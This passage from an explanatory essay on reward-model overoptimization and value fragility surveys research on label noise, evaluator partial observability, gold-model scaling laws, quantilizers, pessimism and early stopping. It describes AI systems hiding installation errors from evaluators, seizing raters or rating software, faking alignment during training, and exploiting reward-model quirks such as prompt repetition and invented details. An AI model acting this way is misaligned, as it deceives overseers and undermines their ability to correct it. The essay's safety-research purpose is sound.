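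The everyday examples show only that ratings can be wrong. Wentworth's case that optimizing them would be fatal relies on an argument about training. Whenever getting a high rating conflicts with producing a good outcome during training, the system gets more reward by pursuing the rating. He therefore expects a capable system to end up pursuing its own concept of the rating process. Once deployed, it might arrange whatever a few cameras can see and neglect everything else, or take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals.

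Tyre objects that developers would penalize such behaviour in training, giving a terrible score to a system that seized its simulated raters. Wentworth answers that a system with a good model of its training would know that the real raters, outside the simulation, assign the scores. It would leave the simulated raters alone because the real ones would disapprove. After deployment, the same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters, since that would secure a high score.

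### Random label noise

Experiments on image recognition seem to count against Yudkowsky's claim. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still identified over 90 percent of the digits in a clean test set. Critics have asked why biased ratings would cause a disaster instead of likewise reducing performance a little.

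The networks succeeded because the correct label was still the most common one. A tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so out of every 101 labels for a digit, about 11 were correct and each wrong label appeared about 10 times. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, certain networks become as accurate as any classifier could be, given enough data. With K possible labels, this holds if the share of wrong labels is below (K−1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90 percent, and about 89 percent of the labels in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment were wrong.

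Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong labels. The networks stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one. In all of these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended only on which digit an image showed, so no particular kind of seven was more likely to be mislabelled than another.

Suppose instead that 1 percent of the images are sevens in an unfamiliar handwriting, and every labeller reads them as ones. A network that learned the labels perfectly would be right about 99 percent of the images and wrong about all of these sevens. More labels would only repeat the mistake, and if the same people also labelled the test set, the network would appear perfect.

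Even the best result in these experiments, 91 percent accuracy, is an average over randomly chosen digits. The model still gets 9 percent of them wrong, and an optimizer might search for those cases. The experiments show that a model can be accurate on average despite random errors in its training labels, but they don't show whether an agent can safely maximize a function learned from ratings with systematic errors.

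### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses one source of systematic error mathematically. In its model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an evaluator compares pairs of histories but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges each history by its expected return under that belief. The larger the difference between the two expected returns, the more reliably the evaluator picks the history with the higher one.

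Infinitely many comparisons by an evaluator who saw everything would reveal the return of every history up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When the evaluator sees only part of each history, and each history always produces the same observations, the standard method instead learns how good each history appears. More comparisons do not shrink the difference between apparent and true return.

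Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which its histories look better than they are, counting histories that look worse as zero. They define underestimation error the same way in the other direction. So for any policy,

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error.

Suppose training finds a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent return. The trained policy then has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent return, so it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimation error "deceptive inflation". They call the smaller underestimation error "overjustification", because the policy gives up some true return to make its good work more visible.

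In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software and can hide the error messages if it fails. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, training favours hiding the errors. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

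Lang and colleagues also consider a learning algorithm that knows what the evaluator believes after each observation. In three of four simulated cases where the standard method failed, this correction led to the best policy, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two histories, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs.

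Suppose the evaluator thinks the two histories equally likely and values each at 5. A learned function that assigns 5 to both fits every comparison, but so does one that assigns 105 to the history with the hidden-error command and −95 to the other, since these values also average 5. Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the evaluator, the uniform error could therefore be 100 or any larger number.

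When the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues show that small enough mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns of all histories, which limits regret. Human feedback can therefore, in principle, establish the premise of the two-epsilon bound. Their proof assumes a finite set of histories, unlimited comparisons and an almost correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. They note that people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment.

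### How much structure and simplicity could help

Covering arguments assume almost nothing about the functions, so real learners may need far fewer examples. For example, if true utility and the proxy are each a sum of 20 functions, one for each number that describes the state, a developer can vary one number at a time. Exact agreement at fewer than 200 suitable test points then gives the same guarantee that would otherwise require 10²⁰ points.

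The states that occur may also have a simple structure. If 20 measurements all depend on three underlying factors, each between 0 and 1, and no measurement changes faster than the factors do, then 1,000 test points cover every state that can arise.

Both assumptions could fail for human values. In Yudkowsky's missing-piece cases, losing one component is supposed to destroy most of the worth of the others, which suggests that value is not a simple sum. An agent that learns to change the 20 measurements separately can also reach states that the three factors never produced, such as a world full of lifeless smiling replicas of people.

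Neural networks seem to exploit structure without anyone specifying it. Researchers often attribute this to a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit the training data with simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work linking this bias to good performance on new data, including experiments in which strengthening it improved results on images. A spike at one terrible state makes a function more complex, so a learner biased toward simple functions would tend to leave it out unless fitting the data required it. This supports Cross and colleagues' expectation that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

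However, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports tasks on which the usual simplicity bias of ReLU networks is not the best one. The paper examines four areas where its authors expected the bias to do harm, including tabular data and cases where a network learns a misleading shortcut. Preferring simple functions works well when a simple process generated the data, but nobody has shown that human values are simple in the relevant sense.

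There is also no proof that the bias leads to accuracy on new cases. Classical learning theory proves that the simplicity of a whole class of models limits the error on new cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that recent explanations of neural networks instead appeal to the simplicity of individual models, which no comparable proof connects to accuracy. Even the classical results concern only average accuracy on cases like those in the training data.

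Cross and colleagues considered using a simplicity prior, which gives simpler functions higher probability, to estimate how likely a catastrophic proxy is. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. A language could have a single symbol for a catastrophic function and need a long program for a good one. The choice of language can make a given function's probability arbitrarily high or low, so an estimate would require evidence about which functions are simple for a particular training method.

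In the dialogue with Wentworth, Tyre gives an optimistic argument that doesn't depend on a precise measure of simplicity. If developers gave a powerful system a trillion examples of happy people, including many borderline cases, the system might not learn Tyre's exact concept, but the examples might rule out every difference that matters. For example, he wouldn't object if the system treated people running as computer programs as better than biological ones, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with unfeeling imitations of people.

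Wentworth thinks that a system could learn a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels, and that things might turn out all right if it pursued that concept. He worries that training on ratings would lead it to pursue the ratings instead. A preference for simple functions wouldn't fix this where the concept and the ratings conflict in the training data, because the concept would predict the ratings less well. If the raters knew everything, the two would agree throughout training, and simplicity might help determine which one the system pursued afterwards.

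Tyre found this plausible but was not fully convinced. He suspected that a system would learn simple aversions, such as an aversion to harming people, before it could model its raters in detail, and that some of these aversions might survive later training. Wentworth thought that a more general intelligence would rely less on such habits, but accepted that this might depend on how the system became powerful. Neither cited an experiment that tested whether the early aversions would persist once the system could model its raters.

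## What happens when learned reward models are optimized

Developers routinely optimize reward models without proof that the models are accurate everywhere. Experiments with language models can show how much quality is lost as a result and which errors are responsible. Quality could fall because the reward model is slightly wrong about every output, or because optimization reaches outputs where the model is badly wrong. The two-epsilon theorem guarantees a small loss only in the first case.

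### How developers train and optimize a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which response they prefer. A network gives each response a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, it predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An option that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the recorded choices.

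Developers then optimize against the reward model by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, or by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, so it can only return responses that the language model might have written without it. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which after enough training can regularly write responses that the original would almost never have written.

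### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a reward model before true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true utility. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's rankings of pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

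Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it erodes. The first row of the table gives their curves, and the other rows follow from them by algebra.

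| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The best-of-n curve, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. According to these curves, the gain from best-of-n selection falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Both curves then fall without limit, but real scores for responses of limited length have a minimum, so the curves must eventually become inaccurate.

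Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size and β shrank as the proxies grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Optimizing a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak or the gap between proxy and gold scores. That is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

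Like regret, a fall in the gold score sets a minimum for the proxy's error. If the gold score falls by 0.4 while the proxy score, measured on the same scale, rises, the proxy's average error must exceed 0.2 at either the earlier or the later outputs.

Gao and colleagues also argue that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, since with such noise a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how the proxy's error varied between kinds of output. Heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score fall. Either way, the proxy's errors at the selected outputs would be much larger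 than its typical errors.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly how best-of-n selection affects the average true reward of a language model with five possible outputs. Two of the outputs are rare and poor, and the proxy overrates them. As n increases, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, much as in the example of the million plans.

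The rise and fall also occurs when people judge the results. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarize text and found that human raters liked the summaries more after a little optimization and less after a lot.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

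The highest gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation among ten trained models, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. A formula based on log M did almost as well (99.0 percent), so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth with the square root of log M also held approximately when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

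They derived the formula from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected gain of any policy with a KL divergence of at most K is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy close to the original can't favour good responses strongly. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If p is 1 and the data are the limiting factor, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 37 percent.

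The model also suggests why a proxy's treatment of unfamiliar responses matters. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, so responses that appear in no comparison get an average score. Optimizing this proxy harder may stop helping but never lowers the expected true reward. For true reward to fall, a proxy must score some responses higher than the evidence justifies. The experiment measured the height of the peak but did not identify these overrated responses.

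### Selecting answers that can be checked

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so researchers don't need another reward model as the standard. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used such tasks to study the outputs that best-of-n actually selects. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at the fraction u of the way up the proxy's ranking, so that Q(0.99) is the quality at the 99th percentile. The expected quality of the selected response is

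V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Selecting from more responses can lower quality only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring responses are worse over that range.

Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on a programming task.

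One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, showed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. The share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 32. The model's ranking was useful overall but misleading among the top-ranked outputs, which are the ones stronger selection favours.

Selecting with three other reward models reduced correctness even at n = 2, and by n = 32 it had fallen by 8 to 17 percentage points. By the formula above, the higher-ranked of two responses is less likely to be correct than a random one only if correctness and rank are negatively correlated across all the responses. These models must therefore have been badly wrong about ordinary programs, not only about a few extreme outputs.

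This may be why ranking accuracy over all responses identified the failures about as well as a measure confined to the top scores. Most of the clear failures here were already visible in the average, although in principle a proxy can do very well on average and still fail at the top.

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When four reward models scored the answers with the questions included, none showed a statistically clear decline. When one of the four, Tulu-3 8B, scored the answers without the questions, its results peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. Both conditions used the same answers, so the decline came from a change in how the model scored them. But hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format may have been partly responsible.

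These results are weak evidence about what happens under stronger selection. If a reward model's only serious errors are in the top thousandth of its scores, a set of 32 responses will include a response scored in that range about 3 percent of the time.

### Searching for the worst errors

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched directly for bad outputs. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. For comparison, they optimized a language model against the target reward model alone, for three times the training length that gave the best results. Human judges then checked 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced a response. The table gives the share of pairs in which the target reward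 model gave a higher score to the response that the judges considered worse.

| Target reward model | Adversarial search | Ordinary overoptimization | Example of a weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Rewards repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Rewards gibberish inside long texts |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Rewards missing punctuation |

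These reward models, among the best of their time, made large errors that a deliberate search could reliably find, but ordinary optimization found far fewer. In a separate test with a gold model, at most 3 percent of the overoptimized responses had an above-average proxy score and a gold score about two standard deviations below normal. Many were good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

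Excessive formatting doesn't clearly match either explanation of why quality falls. A reward model may overvalue each heading or list only slightly, which is a small error on an ordinary answer. If the language model keeps adding them, the error grows, like the slightly misjudged side effect that became disastrous once an agent could produce a million units of it.

The researchers then tried to correct these errors by adding about 1,000 of the bad responses to the reward model's training data as examples of what not to prefer. The new reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, but language models trained against it stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps. This is some of the best evidence that errors at unusual outputs contribute to the decline, because correcting them greatly changed the result of optimization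 but barely changed average accuracy.

AI models judged that last comparison, and their judgments may be unreliable. In the same study, people confirmed that 83 percent of the supposedly bad responses for the 70-billion-parameter reward model were bad, but a large Llama model confirmed only 24 percent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that AI judges may misjudge the same responses as the reward model. A gold model that makes the same mistakes as its proxy will also understate how much quality has fallen.

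### Errors on ordinary outputs

Reward models also make substantial errors without any optimization. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. One language model proposed features that the reward model might wrongly favour, and others rewrote responses to add each feature while changing little else. Under a strict statistical test, 10 of the 17 candidate features, including three spaces between words, raised the reward and made the response worse according to an AI judge.

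Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding invented details to answers about events that never happened. The additions raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the invented version only 16 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.5-point lead implies that people will prefer the invented version 92 percent of the time. The researchers measured errors that an optimizer could exploit, but they didn't train a language model against these scores to see whether it would.

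*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in five reward models. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that preference but overcorrected, so these models penalized correct answers for being long.

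*reWordBench* (2025) reports that minor changes that preserve a text's meaning sometimes push leading reward models well below chance accuracy. Two responses can mean the same thing to a person and get very different scores, so there is less reason to expect a reward model checked on one response to be about as accurate on similar ones.

### From reward models to value fragility

The optimization in these experiments is weak compared with the kind the fragility thesis is about. Selecting the best of 60,000 responses has a KL divergence of only about 10. Making a language model always give an answer that it would originally have written once in 10⁵⁰ attempts requires a divergence of about 115. At that divergence, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula, data would remain the limiting factor until there were about 10⁵⁰ comparisons. Real reward models can do better than the formula implies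 because they generalize from one response to others, but nobody has tested whether this generalization would be enough under such strong optimization.

The kind of optimization would also differ. The language models in these experiments could only write text for a fixed reward model to score. They could not rewrite the reward model, mislead the people who had trained it or rearrange the world. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for systems that can manipulate the proxy.

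Even a complete failure of a reward model would not show that an AI system has slightly wrong values. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, and the harm comes from the rule for choosing among its outputs. It therefore tests fairly directly what happens when a proxy is maximized, but it does not test what the language model would pursue by itself. Reinforcement learning does change the language model, but a model that learns to write overlong answers may have picked up a habit without acquiring the goal of a high score. Tyre and Wentworth disagreed about what such training produces, and a falling gold score is compatible with either view.

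## Ways to limit the loss without accuracy everywhere

A proxy that is accurate only on familiar states can still be useful if the agent doesn't maximize it over every state it can reach. Several methods restrict the agent this way, and all of them limit the loss by giving up possible gains from unfamiliar states.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. With q = 0.1, the agent would pick from the top tenth, by proxy score, of what a human might do.

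Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies the probabilities inside it by 1/q to make them sum to 1. All other actions get a probability of zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so the proxy's expected error at the chosen action is at most

Σ (D(a)/q) |û(a) − u(a)| = (average error)/q.

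This is the coverage inequality with C = 1/q. If the average error is 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the expected error is at most 0.0001. In the earlier example with a million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the worthless plan. Its expected true utility is about 0.985, compared with 0.99 for the best plan.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers give the best guarantee of this kind. If an agent makes one action 1,000 times as likely as D does, and all the hidden costs fall on that action, the expected cost is 1,000 times what it was under D. To keep this factor at 1/q or less, the agent must make no action more than 1/q times as likely as D does. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected proxy score by raising the top-ranked actions to their maximum probability first,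 as a quantilizer does. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same agent from the assumption that the proxy is accurate on average over D and wrong in the worst possible places. This agent does nothing if it can't guarantee a positive true utility.

The limit applies to excellent actions as well as terrible ones. Suppose one plan in 100,000 under the trusted distribution is excellent, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the average error is again one in a million.

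| q | Highest possible chance of picking an excellent plan | Largest possible expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 1 |

If only one plan in ten million were excellent, an agent would need a q of one in ten million to pick one reliably. The bound on expected error would then be 10, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer is therefore useful for finding rare, excellent plans only if the average error is well below the probability of such a plan. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from a generalization bound, which is a statistical limit on how wrong a learned function is likely to be on new cases. The agent would then optimize less in unfamiliar situations.

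The guarantee also depends on what the trusted distribution contains. If one human action in a thousand is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster a tenth of the time. The average error has to be calculated so that overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Suppose two actions are equally common, but one is 1,000 units better than its proxy score and the other is 1,000 units worse. The signed errors average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might always pick the overrated action. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms have no limit and only their signed average is known, copying the trusted distribution exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee.

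Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward and stay upright, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, and earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey had 380 demonstrations of it, so the top one percent was only about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

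MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a human might take an action a tenth of the time that is harmless once but ruinous ten times in a row. The human would take it ten times in a row in about one of every ten billion ten-step attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 might do so in every attempt. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole policies. For problems with finitely many states and actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy under a limit of this kind. But a long plan that differs from human habits at every step is extremely improbable under D, so this limit also excludes most new long plans.

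### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

Sometimes a developer knows how uncertain the proxy is at each state. Suppose the proxy is within b(s) of true utility at every state s, where b(s) is small for familiar states and may be huge for others. A pessimistic agent subtracts this margin before choosing, so it picks the state ŝ with the highest û(s) − b(s). For any other reachable state s′,

u(ŝ) ≥ û(ŝ) − b(ŝ) ≥ û(s′) − b(s′) ≥ u(s′) − 2b(s′).

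The first and last steps use the limit on the proxy's error, and the middle step holds because the agent chose ŝ. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2b(s′) worse than s′, however large the limit on the error is at other states. Subtracting the margin removes every overestimate, so by the one-sided bound the loss can come only from underestimating s′.

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying out actions, uses the same method. Under its standard guarantees, the learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the sum of the margins along that other policy's path. These margins also account for uncertainty about what follows each action. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well.

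In the simplest case, an agent makes a single choice among 1,000 options, using independent and unbiased ratings between 0 and 1. A standard statistical inequality shows that, with at least 95 percent probability, every option's average rating is within √(5.3/n) of its true utility, where n is the number of ratings for that option. A pessimistic agent that uses these margins then does at most 0.15 worse than any option that has 1,000 ratings. For an option with only 10 ratings, the limit is 1.46, which is more than the full range of utility, so the agent might miss that option's entire value.

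The margins b(s) can also come from a limit on how steeply the functions change. If neither function changes by more than L per unit of distance, and they agree within ε₀ at the test points, then b(s) can be ε₀ plus 2L times the distance from s to the nearest test point. When 20 numbers describe each state, the earlier covering argument needed 10²⁰ test points to guarantee even modest accuracy everywhere. With a thousand test points, a pessimistic agent is guaranteed to choose a state at most 2ε₀ worse than the best test point.

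The drawback is that the agent may ignore an excellent option it knows little about. If a familiar option scores 0.80 with a margin of 0.02 and an unfamiliar one scores 0.95 with a margin of 0.40, the agent picks the familiar one, even if the unfamiliar one is really worth 1.

The method fails if a margin is too small. Neural networks can be overconfident about strange inputs, and an agent that searches for the highest û − b will favour states where b is too small. If the ratings are biased, collecting more of them shrinks the calculated margins without correcting the bias.

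### Stopping before true reward falls

Training usually changes a policy gradually, and true return may rise before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) works out when to stop. The paper represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, giving the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times counting less. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible lists form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function determines the direction in which return increases fastest.

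Karwowski and colleagues measure the proxy's error by the angle θ between its direction and that of the true reward. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change this angle, and an angle of zero means the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

If training starts inside the solid, it first moves in the proxy's direction, and true return rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. Let φ be the angle between its new direction and the proxy's. The angle between its new direction and the true reward's could be as large as φ + θ. If φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, true return might fall.

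The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees when cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial value. The table shows the calculation for θ = 20 degrees, where sin θ is 0.34.

| Angle φ between training direction and proxy | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Lowest possible true gain per unit of distance | Decision |
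|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.94 | Continue |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.17 | Continue |
| 75° | 0.26 | −0.09 | Stop |

The policy where training stops has the highest guaranteed true return of any policy along the training path, given only that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a method that maximizes this worst-case return over all policies, which is another form of pessimism.

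They tested early stopping in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments without early stopping. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but the agents lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

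Early stopping works well in the example with a million plans, where θ is about 0.2 degrees. If the agent starts by choosing at random and the developer knows θ exactly, training stops when about 23,000 high-scoring plans still have some probability. Expected true utility is then about 0.98, and the agent picks the worthless plan about once in 8,000 choices. If the developer knows only that θ is at most 5 degrees, training stops when about 200,000 plans remain, and expected true utility is about 0.93.

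If the developer's limit on θ is too low, the agent may lose as much as it would without early stopping. Several comments on the blog post introducing the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, were about how to find such a limit. One of the researchers replied that the angle depends on the rewards for all states and actions, including those that hardly ever occur. Two reward functions can therefore be far apart by this measure even if they seem close on the states a policy usually visits. For example, if they agree on 1 percent of cases and are unrelated on the rest, the angle between them is roughly 89 degrees, and training would have to stop at almost the first turn.

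Another commenter expected early stopping to be useless for this reason. In a platform game where the proxy rewards moving right, a character that starts moving right also becomes more likely to fall into a pit. The agent's early progress is therefore consistent with a true reward for falling into pits. Someone replied that a limit on θ can exclude such a reward, but agreed that finding the limit is a big open question.

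### New judgements where the policy goes

The blog post also suggests alternating between training the policy and collecting more data about the reward, so that the developer learns just enough to continue safely. Langlois's rough training procedure, mentioned earlier as a use of the one-sided bound, has a similar loop:

1. People record what humans do in various states and give each example its true reward. The developer fits a proxy that doesn't underestimate these rewards.
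2. The developer trains a policy to maximize the proxy.
3. The developer records what this policy does, without asking anyone to score it.
4. People add more scored examples of human behaviour.
5. The developer lowers the proxy's scores for the policy's recorded behaviour as far as possible without underestimating the human examples, then returns to step 2.

If this process removes the large errors that matter for the one-sided bound, the policy will do about as well as the humans or better. Judges only have to give correct scores to things that humans have done. But step 5 lowers the scores of unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad. If the proxy is flexible enough, the policy may choose only among things that humans already do. It could still do better than the humans by choosing their best actions more often.

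Asking judges to score the policy's own behaviour would keep more of the possible gains. In the example with a million plans, the agent proposes the worthless plan, the judges score it at 0, and the agent then picks the best plan. By the one-sided bound, the judges don't have to check any other plans, as long as the proxy doesn't badly underestimate the best one. However, the judges may have to correct many overrated plans before the agent proposes a good one. When Bukharin and colleagues corrected a reward model in a similar way, they delayed the fall in quality but didn't end it.

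This approach requires much more of the judges. Before the agent does anything irreversible, they have to evaluate strange plans that it chose for their high scores. If their judgements contain the same error as the proxy, another round of judgements will not correct it.

### What an agent gives up by avoiding unfamiliar states

Without new information, no method can both avoid bad unfamiliar options and take good ones that look the same. Suppose a familiar option is worth 0.5 and an unfamiliar one is worth either 1 or 0. The agent has the same data in both cases, so it must pick the unfamiliar option with the same probability x. Its expected loss is 0.5(1 − x) if the option is good and 0.5x if it is bad. Choosing x = 0.5 minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is then 0.25.

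If the bad outcome is worth −99 instead of 0, the best guarantee comes from x = 0.005. The agent then almost never tries the unfamiliar option and gives up nearly all of the possible gain.

This sacrifice could be enormous for the long-run future. In the earlier example, everyday outcomes were worth at most 1 and the best spacefaring future was worth 1,000,000. An agent that accepts only everyday outcomes therefore has a regret of at least 999,999, almost the same as an agent that fills the galaxy with paperclips. But the cautious agent may leave the better futures available, so people can learn more about them and pursue one later.

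### Correcting the agent over time

Grace made a related reply to value fragility in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. If an AI system doesn't abruptly take over the world, people can keep modifying it, changing its role and building new systems. The outcome then depends on how strongly the system's errors push the world away from good futures compared with how strongly people can push back. She described this as a race between the speed of correction and the growth of AI influence.

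A simple model shows why both speeds matter. If a system's errors destroy 1 percent of achievable value each year and people repair half of the accumulated damage each year, the loss will settle at about 2 percent. If they can repair only a twentieth of it each year, the loss will settle at about 20 percent, and if they can repair none of it, the loss will keep growing. How much lasting harm a slightly wrong utility function does therefore depends on how well people can correct its effects.

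Grace saw a danger that a system could gain power so quickly that its errors become permanent. She thought that by then its values might be good enough to produce a future people would recognise as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible. One commenter objected that this wouldn't hold for a system that only pretends to share people's goals during training. In that case, training would no longer push its real goal towards the right one, so the goal could be completely wrong, and the system might prevent people from correcting it.

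Steven Byrnes pointed out in another comment that people might still be able to correct a system even if it became powerful very quickly. If it understood and respected their desire for autonomy and control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then refuse, and change course later.

In terms of the two-epsilon bound, asking permission reduces the set of states that the system can reach by itself. Its utility function then needs to be accurate only on reversible outcomes and on those that people approve. But the system has to recognise which steps are irreversible, including steps unlike any in its training. If it mistakes a permanent change for a reversible one, it will go ahead without asking. Even when it does ask, people need to understand the proposal well enough to refuse a bad one. Asking also takes time, and people may turn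 down excellent plans because they can't tell them from dangerous ones.

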